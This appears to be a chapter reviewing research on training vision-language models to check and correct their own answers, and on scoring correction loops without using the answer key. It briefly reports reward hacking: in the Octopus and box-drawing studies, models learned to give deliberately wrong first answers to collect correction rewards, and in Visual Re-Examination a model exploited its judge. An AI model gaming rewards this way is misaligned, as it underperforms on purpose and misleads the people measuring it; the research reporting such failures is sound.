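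## Training models to check and correct themselves

Most of the loops described so far use prompts and stopping rules without changing the model itself. A builder with labelled data and GPUs can also train the model to correct itself. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to imitate worked examples. *Preference training* shows it a better and a worse response to the same input. *Reinforcement learning* lets it make attempts and rewards the successful ones. All three can teach the model the format of a correction without teaching it to fix its mistakes. For example, after supervised training, Tripathy and Krishnan's box-drawing model revised its boxes but made them worse.

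### Why prompts and ordinary rewards fall short

In *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024), three small VLMs answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and then revised their answers. One revision prompt asked for a general review, and three directed the model to re-examine the image, for example to look for missed details. Accuracy fell after revision in 70 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Even with the best prompt overall, MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 61.7% to 48.5%.

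Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely teaches models to correct themselves. The model writes several attempts at each question, called *rollouts*, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. It can reinforce corrections only if some attempts contain them, and few do.

In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and let it continue. Only 0.3% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 79.8% to 79.9%. The model repaired about 1.5% of its initially wrong answers. With prompting for corrections during reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that went from wrong to right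 stayed below 1%.

Keeping the first answer can also earn more reward. Suppose a model initially gets 80% of the training questions right, and its revisions early in training correct 10% of the wrong answers but spoil 5% of the right ones. Revising every answer would lower its average reward from 0.80 to 0.78, so training favours repeating the first answer.

Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can stop a model from revising its answers. Their models propose a path through a maze, see it drawn on the map, and either revise it or finish. After supervised training, Qwen3-VL 4B took an average of 4.57 turns in mazes larger than those it had trained on, and revising added 11.0 percentage points to its accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this to exactly two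 turns, one to propose a path and one to finish, so revising no longer added anything. Accuracy rose by a percentage point on the familiar maze sizes but fell from 40.8% to 36.0% on the larger ones.

### Sherlock's diagnosis

*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) first tested whether VLMs that reason step by step can already correct themselves. The models tested were LLaVA-CoT, trained on worked examples, and VL-Rethinker, trained with reinforcement learning.

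In the first test, a text model introduced an error into one influential step in the first half of the reasoning, and the VLM continued from there. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. Ding and Zhang searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "however" and "check". On MathVista, these appeared in 10.4% of LLaVA-CoT's responses and 9.4% of VL-Rethinker's. Only 27.9% of those LLaVA-CoT responses and 63.8% of those VL-Rethinker responses ended in the right answer. A word search misses unannounced corrections, but overall accuracy was so low that few of them can have succeeded.

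In the second test, the models revised complete answers after a general correction prompt or a critique from another model. Neither helped, and it made little difference which model wrote the critique. Ding and Zhang chose to train models to revise complete answers because a prompt can reliably trigger this kind of correction, whereas a model may never pause in the middle of its reasoning.

### Sherlock's three stages

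The training starts from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and uses 20,000 annotated examples in two sets of 10,000:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A model trained on the first set answers the questions in the second. Its answers are usually worse than the annotated ones, which gives a weak and a good answer to each question. The base model then learns two tasks: writing the good answer from the question alone, and writing it after seeing the weak answer and an instruction to correct it.
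2. **Preference training on endings.** A program cuts each annotated answer from the first set at a random step and adds noise to the image. The model continues from the cut, which produces a worse ending to the same beginning. Training teaches it to replace the worse ending with the better one, and not to do the reverse when it starts from the better answer.
3. **Self-training.** The model answers 5,000 questions without labels and corrects each answer three times. If all three corrections agree, the last becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is the first answer with its ending rewritten from a noisy image. The model trains on these pairs, and the stage then runs once more with new questions.

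The second stage compares only the endings of answers because a wrong answer often starts with correct steps. For a question about revenue growth, the model may find the right row, read the wrong column and then calculate correctly. Training on the whole answer would also push the model to change its choice of row. In the self-training stage, a version trained by comparing whole answers became worse at correction than the model from the second stage.

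However, the cut is random, so training doesn't involve locating the first error. At run time, the model still receives its whole answer and rewrites all of it.

Some pairs differ far more than others, and Sherlock adjusts for this with a setting called β, which limits how far a pair can move the model from its previous version:

β = 1 / (4 × (0.5 + (i/n)^(0.5 + ε/2)))

Here i is the step where the cut falls, n is the number of steps and ε is the strength of the noise. An early cut with heavy noise gives an obviously bad ending and a β near 0.5, so the model changes less. A cut at the last step gives a β of 0.17 and a larger update.

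The third stage needs no labels because it treats agreement as correctness. This is also its weakness: if a misreading persists through three corrections, it becomes an example of a good answer.

### What Sherlock gained

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the corrected answers come from three rounds:

| Model | First answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, before training | 58.7 | not reported |
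| Sherlock, stage 1 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Sherlock, stage 2 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Sherlock, stage 3 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-CoT (100,000 annotated examples) | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Mulberry (260,000) | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Most of the gain over the base model comes from better first answers, and correction adds 1.3 points. Learning to correct seems to improve the first answer too. With the same 20,000 examples, the model scored 62.0 on first answers after ordinary supervised training and 62.8 when training included the correction task. A majority vote over eight answers from the final model reached 65.1 but took twice as long as three corrections.

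Training also made the model more sensitive to critiques. Critiques from Qwen2.5-VL 7B raised its average score to 64.9, while those from Critic-V and another trained critic lowered it to 63.2 and 62.9, respectively. Builders therefore need to test an outside critic before adding it to a model trained this way.

Sherlock is trained to revise its answers but not to decide when to stop. In one experiment on MathVista, Ding and Zhang added a separately trained verifier, MM-Verify, to judge each answer. The loop ended when MM-Verify accepted an answer. When it rejected one, they added its critique to the next correction prompt.

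| Method | Accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52.0 | 3.3 |
| Three corrections, no verifier | 54.0 | 13.2 |
| Parallel answers, verifier and vote | 55.1 | 40.2 |
| Corrections until the verifier accepts | 55.9 | 8.7 |

With the verifier, GPU use fell from 13.2 to 8.7 hours, a saving of 34%, although the paper reports 40%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, or 19 more correct answers on the 1,000 questions. The verifier both supplied critiques and signalled when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two raised accuracy.

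### Making corrections out of ordinary attempts

Octopus, a method by Ding and colleagues, directly addresses the shortage of corrections. Each response contains a first answer, a special marker and a second answer. The model therefore corrects itself within one response, but a program can still trigger the correction by inserting the marker.

Suppose the model responds eight times to a question about an accounts page. Five responses are right in both halves and three are wrong in both, so none contains a correction. Joining every first half to every second half gives 64 combinations, and 3 × 5 = 15 of them go from wrong to right. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds combinations to make a training group of 16, giving priority to wrong-to-right ones and balancing right and wrong endings. If all eight responses are wrong in both halves, no combination can contain a correction.

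The second half of each combination was a reply to a different first answer, so it has to be a complete answer in itself for the combination to make sense. An initial round of supervised training on 10,000 examples teaches the model this format. The model may therefore be learning to answer well after a wrong attempt, more than to find the error in that attempt.

Ding and colleagues also tried a reward scheme from earlier work that gives 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving a wrong first answer even when its reasoning was correct, then fixing it, which earned 1 instead of 0.75.

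Their solution has two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer affects the training, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so writing a wrong one on purpose brings no benefit. In the second stage, the first answer counts too, but only when both answers are right or both are wrong. Otherwise, when a right answer follows a wrong one, the reward would also reinforce the wrong answer.

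| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Octopus without combinations | 67.4 |
| Octopus with random combinations | 68.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 attempts per question | 70.7 |
| Octopus, 8 attempts expanded to 16 | 71.7 |

Selecting combinations instead of using random ones adds 3.1 points. Octopus gains only 1.0 point over ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 real attempts, but each training step takes 28% less time because generating attempts is slow.

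Octopus doesn't learn when to stop either, because it always writes a second answer. Inserting more markers makes it revise again, which further raised accuracy on MMStar, although the training included only one correction.

### Using corrections to improve the first answer

Self-Correction Learning, a method from He and colleagues, uses both good and bad corrections as training data. A model answers about 27,000 multiple-choice questions and revises each answer, and the method keeps only the cases where the revision changed whether the answer was right. The correct answer in each pair is labeled as preferred. Preference training then uses only the question and image as the prompt, as if both answers were first attempts.

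First answers improved by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the model, averaged across eight benchmarks. Training the models only to imitate the preferred answers gave 0.6 to 1.3 points, more than half the gain in each case. The contrast with the rejected answers added the rest.

The method uses the benchmark's correct answers to choose the preferred response, although He and colleagues describe it as learning without external feedback. They also noticed that some corrections were lucky guesses, which the method treats as good reasoning.

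The trained model does not learn how to revise or when to stop. It needs only one call per question, so a builder who already has labelled pages can use this method instead of a loop.

### Three ways to reward checking

Three methods from 2026 reward the checking itself. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to alternate between solving, verifying and correcting in one response. *Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Visual Re-Examination, which trains a model to write a reflection about the image before its final answer. VRRL (Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model its own proposal drawn on the image.

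| Method | What earns a reward | Does the model get a new view? | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVSR | A teacher model's preference for the whole response, including its checks | No | The model's own check |
| Visual Re-Examination | A right answer and a reflection that seems to add visual detail, with penalties for bad format | No, but the reflection has to refer to the image | The end of a fixed format |
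| VRRL | A right final proposal, or partial credit for improvement | Yes, after every proposal | The model's command to finish, or the cap of eight turns |

**SVSR.** Qian and colleagues began with 5,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then let a teacher VLM rank the model's own responses for preference training. They measured the checking separately from the final score (in %):

| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Verdicts right | Errors detected | Repair rate | Damage rate |
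|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.9 | 48.2 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| After supervised training | 56.1 | 61.9 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| After preference training | 69.2 | 69.2 | 23.1 | 2.9 |

Supervised training alone made the model correct more of its wrong answers but also spoil more of its right ones. By the earlier formula, correction raises accuracy only when starting accuracy is below a certain threshold, which fell from 89% to 76%. Preference training brought the threshold back to 89%, with a repair rate more than twice the original.

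The final model detects 69% of errors, so its false acceptance rate is about 31%. Since 69% of all its verdicts are correct, it must also accept about 69% of correct answers. J is therefore about 0.38, well below the 0.6 of the verifier in the running example.

SVSR learns when to stop, because a passed check ends the correction. After preference training, it made fewer attempts on easy problems and as many or slightly more on hard ones. But the reward doesn't require a check to use the image, and a teacher may prefer a check that merely reads well. The paper also cites several datasets with placeholder addresses, which is a reason to treat its numbers cautiously.

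The verification method matters in any check prompt. The model tended to approve answers when it verified them by solving the problem again. Its verdicts were more balanced, but less accurate overall, when it assumed the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction.

**Visual Re-Examination.** Lv and colleagues build their training examples from questions that Qwen2.5-VL 7B gets right only some of the time, along with some it always gets right. They show the model the image again with its earlier reasoning, and the model writes a reflection. They keep the response for training only if its final answer is right.

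In the reinforcement learning that follows, a correct answer adds 0.6 to the reward and an acceptable reflection adds 0.4. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, judges whether the reflection adds relevant detail from the image. Because it has no access to the image, an invented detail can receive the same reward as a real one. Accuracy peaked at about 100 training steps and collapsed after 150, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the trained model exploiting the reward.

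Some evidence suggests that the model looks at the image again when it reflects. Its attention to the image rises during the reflection, while the untrained model's attention fades as the text grows longer. On V\*-Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, accuracy rose 7.4 points, from 76.4% to 83.8%, with 3.7 of those points coming from supervised training. However, the model can still misread the parts of the image it attends to.

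A model can also reach the right answer through an unsound correction, which an accuracy reward would still count as a success. In one printed geometry example, the reflection doesn't resolve a contradiction, and the model jumps from a diameter of 10 to the correct 10√2 without a valid step.

The format requires a reflection in every response, so the model learns how to write one but not how to judge whether it is worthwhile.

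**VRRL.** In Tang and colleagues' pointing task, the model must give the coordinates of a heading or value in a table. After each attempt, a program draws a red dot at that position and returns a crop around it. The dot shows where the model pointed without revealing where the target is. Prompting alone achieved little. Qwen2.5-VL 3B repeated its earlier position in 77% of its runs on small tables.

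VRRL adds three things to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **Credit for improvement.** A wrong final position still earns something if the later attempts moved closer. Rewarding only the final distance made the model improve its first attempt and stop revising.
- **Training on later turns.** The updates start at a random turn and ignore everything before it. The model can then learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.
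- **Saved positions.** A third of the training starts from up to 500 stored runs instead of a fresh question. Most of them had ended in a wrong answer, but 30% end at a correct position, so that the model also practises stopping.

The training used headings in small tables. The tests moved to larger tables, inner cells and charts (accuracy in %):

| Test | 3B, ordinary RL | 3B, VRRL | 7B, ordinary RL | 7B, VRRL |
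|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tables | 78.6 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Inner cells | 13.5 | 20.3 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Bar charts | 30.7 | 33.5 | 46.8 | 57.0 |
| Scatter plots | 37.2 | 40.3 | 86.0 | 89.7 |

Tang and colleagues tested the version of each model that was most accurate on a separate sample of larger tables, so the first row does not purely test how the models handle unfamiliar material. The mazes give clearer evidence of correction. On the larger mazes, Qwen3-VL 4B reached 52.2% accuracy with VRRL, including 23.0 points from revising, compared with 36.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

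Of the three methods, VRRL most clearly teaches both revision and stopping. The model stopped early on familiar tables and kept refining on unfamiliar ones. The method requires a proposal that a program can draw, such as a point or a path. On an accounts page, it could help a model locate the 2023 heading, but it wouldn't check the growth calculation. Zhang and colleagues, who described "modality disconnect", also train on reflections with marks drawn on the image, but they use supervised examples. They include single-turn examples so that the model can still answer in one pass.

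### Learning to judge

Developers can also train a model only to check its own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, text models solved maths problems and then earned rewards solely for judging those solutions correctly. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that a model could not do well by approving everything.

This also improved their answers, about as much as training them to answer did. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and the accuracy of verdicts on another model's solutions (in %):

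| Model | Answers, trained to answer | Answers, trained to judge | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, trained to answer | Verdicts, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The 7B model trained to judge also wrote answers about a quarter as long. The paper concludes that learning to answer doesn't improve verification, but it improved the 7B model's verification almost as much as verification training did.

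This training teaches the model to judge whether its answer is right, which a loop needs to know when to stop, but it doesn't teach the model how to revise. A separately trained verifier such as OmniVerifier can also judge answers, but it leaves the generator's own answers unchanged. For the accounts pages, the training data would be equal numbers of the model's own right and wrong readings of labelled pages. The experiments used only text, so it is unknown whether learning to judge readings of a table would also make a VLM read tables better.

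## Testing whether the loop improves answers

A builder tests a loop by running it on questions with known answers and comparing the results with those of simpler methods. The builder should use the answer key only for scoring, after the loop has finished. If the builder also uses it to decide when the loop stops or which answer counts, the score is for a system that nobody can run in practice, where the correct answers are unknown.

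### Gains that come from the answer key

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 how large this effect can be. Reflexion and a similar method called RCI had both reported large gains with oracle stopping. Huang and colleagues first repeated this set-up with up to two rounds of correction. They then removed the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer (accuracy in %):

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, stopping by the key | Two rounds, no key |
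|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All six gains became losses, although GPT-3.5's loss on HotpotQA is a single question out of 100.

Oracle stopping cannot lower accuracy, because the loop never changes a right answer and keeps every change that happens to produce one. CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, has five options per question. A program that guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out would correct half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

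*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models' corrections with random guessing. Five text models answered 709 four-option questions, were told whether each answer was right, and then answered again. Guessing at random among the other three options would correct 33.3% of wrong answers on average. Llama-3.1-405B corrected 16.8%, Mistral-Large 17.1%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. All five scored higher with this feedback than when they revised without it, partly because they kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right.

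Oracle stopping can still show what a perfect verifier would add, and Samanta and colleagues label one set of their results that way. Their method raised LLaMA-8B from 21% to 67% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, when the answer key identified wrong answers. A majority vote over ten samples reached 31%. This doesn't show that correction beats voting, because only the correction method had help from the key. With the same help, eliminating one option after each failure would reach 100% within three retries.

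### A box-drawing loop that seemed to work

Tripathy and Krishnan found the same problem in their own results. An earlier version of their June 2026 paper concluded that a trained loop beat a single answer. They rescored the same runs without the answer key and reversed the conclusion.

The task is to draw a box around the object described by a phrase, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, proposes a box. A program draws it in red on the image and tells the model to examine the box, find its errors and correct it. The model goes through this correction step twice, which gives three boxes per image. A box counts as right if its overlap with the correct one is at least 50%, where overlap means the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

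Training used 2,400 examples and had two stages:

1. **Supervised training.** The model's own inaccurate first boxes served as starting points. A program moved each one in steps towards the correct box, and a larger VLM wrote the reasoning for each step. Tripathy and Krishnan had first tried starting from randomly shifted copies of the correct boxes, but the model then learned to place its first box badly on purpose.
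2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model made eight attempts per example. The reward was the last box's overlap with the correct one, plus a small bonus for readable boxes.

On 505 test images, the untrained model placed 79.6% of its boxes correctly with a single ordinary prompt. After either stage of training, the loop scored 82.0% when the best of its three boxes was selected using the answer key, a gain of 2.4 percentage points, or 12 images. Because the first box is one of the three, this scoring method can never show that the loop did worse than its first box.

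The other rules in the table need no answer key (accuracy in %). The confidence rules use a separate check described below.

| Box returned | Supervised training only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last box | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Stop when two boxes in a row overlap by 90% | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Stop at a confidence of 50% | 69.3 | 75.6 |
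| Stop at a confidence of 90% | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| Most confident of the three | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Best of the three, by the answer key | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Every usable rule that iterates did worse than returning the first box. Running both refinements lowered the score by 15.6 points. Reinforcement learning reduced that drop to 5.5 points, mostly by teaching the model to change its box less.

In the loop, only 17.0% of the untrained model's last boxes were right, compared with 79.6% of its plain single answers. Refinement explains only part of this fall, which Tripathy and Krishnan present as the true effect of iterating without training. The longer loop prompt had already cut the accuracy of the first box to 41.4%, and many of the last boxes were unreadable. Returning the last readable box gives 48.7%, still 31 points below a plain single answer. A program can tell whether a box is readable without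 knowing the right answer, although the paper treats this figure as an oracle result.

### Why the model could not pick its best box

After reinforcement learning, the first of the three boxes was already the best for 90% of images, so the later boxes could add little. Using the answer key to pick the best box helped mainly on the hardest fifth of images, where it raised the average overlap from about 0.10 to 0.20, but most of those boxes were still wrong. On the easy images, which made up 66% of the set, refinement after supervised training made 63% of the boxes at least slightly worse.

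To test whether the model could recognise its better boxes, Tripathy and Krishnan drew each box on the image and asked the model whether it was correct. They took the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. The correlation between confidence and the box's overlap with the correct box was about 0.22, so confidence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in box quality. Confidence averaged 40%, although most boxes were right.

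After reinforcement learning, choosing the most confident box found the best one for 84.6% of images, but always choosing the first box did better, at 90%.

A further experiment changed only the box drawn on the image before the first refinement, which was the model's own box, the correct box, or a mirror image of the correct box. The table gives the average overlap between the model's next box and the correct one. For the first boxes, the average overlaps were 0.72 and 0.71.

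| Box drawn on the image | Supervised training only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mirrored | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The model fixed only 14% to 18% of its misses even when the right answer was drawn on the image, compared with 11% to 13% when it saw its own box. The drawing had some effect, since the mirrored box lowered the overlap, so Tripathy and Krishnan go too far when they conclude that the model doesn't read the drawn box at all. The prompt also still contained the model's own earlier coordinates and told it to find errors in the red box, even when the box was correct. A model that followed those instructions had reason to move away from a correct box.

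The study tested one 4-billion-parameter model with two refinements, one object per image and a single self-check prompt. Its results are good evidence against iterating in that setup, but they don't show that larger models or separate verifiers would fail too.

### Three scores and two gaps

To prevent such mistakes, Tripathy and Krishnan propose reporting three scores. Let m(t) be 1 if the answer after t corrections is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stopping rule π chooses one answer per question without the key:

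single = average of m(0)

usable(π) = average of m at the round chosen by π

oracle = average of the highest m(t) in each run

Two differences follow from these scores:

gain from iterating = highest usable(π) among rules that iterate − single

oracle gap = oracle − highest usable(π) among all rules, including the first answer

A positive gain is the reason to build a loop. The oracle gap measures how much better the system would be if it always picked the best answer it produced. This gap has to be read alongside the gain, because a model that always repeats its first answer has an oracle gap of zero but no gain.

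The paper reports a gain from iterating of −11.1 points after supervised training and −3.8 after reinforcement learning. Both figures exclude self-verification, the rule that keeps the most confident box, although the protocol counts it as usable. Including it changes the gains to −7.3 and −3.2, which are still negative, so the conclusion stays the same.

The protocol also uses the answer key when it chooses the best of several rules by their test scores, which favours rules that did well on those questions by chance. This doesn't weaken a negative result, because even the best-scoring rule did worse than the first box. A builder who hopes to show a gain should choose the rule on separate data.

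### Larger models and trained editors

Other studies of locating things in images have found gains without oracle stopping. *Chain-of-Ground* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop that needs no training on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark for locating controls on screenshots. The program marks the model's first guess on the screenshot, and the model answers again. With one correction, Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger relative of the model in the box-drawing study, improved from 63.9% to 66.7%. The loop ran for a fixed number of steps and returned the last answer, so a real system could do the same. A three-step version reached 68.4%, but it used a different model at each step, so that figure doesn't measure self-correction.

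*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) tested the same loop with models of different strength. The model proposes a location, receives a sharp crop with the spot marked, and either confirms it or proposes another, up to a cap on rounds. The loop clearly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's results but worsened Qwen3-VL-8B's, because Qwen revised correct answers. After training on a stronger model's corrections and then reinforcement learning, the 8B model scored 73.0% on OSWorld-G, another screenshot benchmark. That is 21.7 points above the untrained model, but the gain combines the effects of training and looping. Scoring only the trained model's first proposals would separate the two.

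In the largest test, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, trained a separate 9-billion-parameter model to edit the coordinates of existing boxes and ran it for exactly two passes on 30,969 examples. The editor raised the average overlap of Qwen3.5-9B's ordinary answers from 82.2% to 84.6%. A version trained to draw boxes with no starting box reached 83.5%, so more than half of the gain may come from the extra training.

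The paper's main system starts from specially trained step-by-step answers, which average 80.7%, and its editor raises that to 85.7%, a gain of 5.0 points. Qwen3.5-9B's ordinary answers score higher than the unedited step-by-step answers, so the system's improvement over the ordinary answers is smaller, at 3.6 points.

Sun and colleagues also gave the editor boxes with planted errors, and one pass raised the average overlap from 58.8% to 86.2%. This large gain may not show that the editor can correct errors, because a model can also do well on this test by ignoring the planted box and drawing a new one. Qwen3.5-9B, without any editor training, reached 83.9% from the same planted boxes, slightly higher than its score without a starting box. The editor also lowered the overlap for 15.5% of the boxes, while Qwen3.5-9B lowered it for 11.4%.

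Together, these results show that the negative finding applies only to weaker correctors. A large model or a specially trained editor can improve boxes and click points over a fixed number of rounds, even without recognising which of its answers is best. Reading a number from a table is a different task, so a builder has to test it separately.

### A test procedure

The following procedure keeps the answer key out of the loop and saves enough information to explain the result:

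1. **Divide the labelled pages.** One part is for choosing prompts, thresholds and the cap, and the other is for the final test. Pages from the same company's accounts belong in the same part, since they share a layout.
2. **Fix the rule in writing.** This includes the prompts, the number of votes, the iteration cap, the answer to return at the cap and the treatment of unreadable output.
3. **Run the loop without the key.** The correct answers should be in a file that the loop's program cannot open. The program saves every candidate, verdict and model call.
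4. **Score the saved runs with a second program.** Unreadable answers count as wrong and stay in the total.
5. **Run the baselines on the same pages.** These are a single answer and a majority vote that uses as many calls as the loop.

A paper's statement that its loop stops when the model is satisfied is not enough to show that the loop runs without access to the correct answer. Self-RefineVQA, for example, lists the correct answer among its inputs. The stopping rule has to be checked in the code.

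The single answer used for comparison needs the best plain prompt available, which may not be the one that starts the loop. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt was too weak in one of the original Self-Refine tasks, which asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words. It didn't clearly say that all the words had to appear, but the feedback prompt checked for missing ones. In a rerun with that first prompt, correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. When the first prompt asked for all the words, a single call reached 81.8%, and correction lowered this to 75.1%. The box-drawing study needed the same precaution, because its loop prompt alone nearly halved the untrained model's accuracy.

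Comparing the loop with a majority vote matters because any method that makes several attempts may gain from the extra attempts alone. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions to school maths problems. The debate raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Bounding boxes rarely match exactly, so the program can instead return the box that overlaps most with the others.

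A second answer written from scratch is another useful baseline. Tao and colleagues compared it with a second answer written by a model given its first answer, running each version ten times. On the four-option questions, including the first answer made no clear difference for four models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. Newer models did no better in a smaller test, where revision took GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

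Although Tao and colleagues report no case where seeing the first answer significantly helped, their table contains one. Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8% on 250 questions about the timing of events, a gain of four or five correct answers. The gain is significant across repeated runs, but repeating a test on the same questions measures the model's randomness and is weak evidence of how the loop would do on new questions.

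Reports should also list results for the different policies side by side, because one policy's results alone don't show what the others would have gained or lost. Zhang lists accuracy for the first answer, for revising every answer, and for a gate that decides in advance whether to revise. On school maths, revising every answer cut one model's accuracy from 10.2% to 3.9%, while the gate kept it at 9.6%. On a test of causal reasoning, revision raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left the answers alone and lost the entire gain.

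### A filled-in report

With the rates from earlier sections, the report for the running example would look like this. The loop runs up to three checks, stops at the first acceptance and returns the latest answer if no answer is accepted. The result for the vote assumes that samples are independent and that two wrong answers match two-thirds of the time.

| Method | Right answers out of 1,000 | Model calls |
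|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 600 | 1,000 |
| Majority vote over three samples | 680 | 3,000 |
| Two corrections without a verifier | 696 | 3,000 |
| Loop | 719 | 2,990 |
| Best of three answers, by the key (not usable) | 804 | – |

Between the first answer and the returned one, 124 pages went from wrong to right and 5 went from right to wrong. Iterating therefore produced a net gain of 119 pages, or 11.9 percentage points.

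These two counts also give the margin of error. If n is the number of pages, then

standard error = √(wrong to right + right to wrong − gain² / n) / n

where the gain is in pages. This gives √(124 + 5 − 119² / 1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 14.0 points. A smaller gain needs more pages. If 13% of the answers again changed between right and wrong, a gain of two points would need about 1,250 pages before the interval excluded zero.

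The same formula can compare the loop with the vote, using the pages that only one of them got right. The loop is ahead by 39 pages, or 3.9 points. If there are 200 such pages, the interval for that lead is 1.1 to 6.7 points. This lead is much less certain than the loop's lead over a single answer.

The oracle gap is 804 − 719 = 85 pages, or 8.5 points. To measure it, the builder has to keep correcting every answer after the real loop would have stopped, which takes extra calls. If the runs ended at the first acceptance, choosing the best saved answer for each page would give only 725 right answers. The gap would appear to be 0.6 points, because the loop would never have tried to correct the 120 wrong answers it accepted at the first check.

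The report should also show how many wrong answers the verifier accepts at each check, because this can reveal why a loop fails. In the example calculated earlier, it accepted 120 of 400, 61 of 202 and 30 of 100, a steady rate of 30%. If the verifier repeated the misreadings behind half of the first wrong answers, the rate would start at 65%, then fall towards 30% once those answers had left the loop. A builder who sees such a drop should try a different verifier before adding more rounds.
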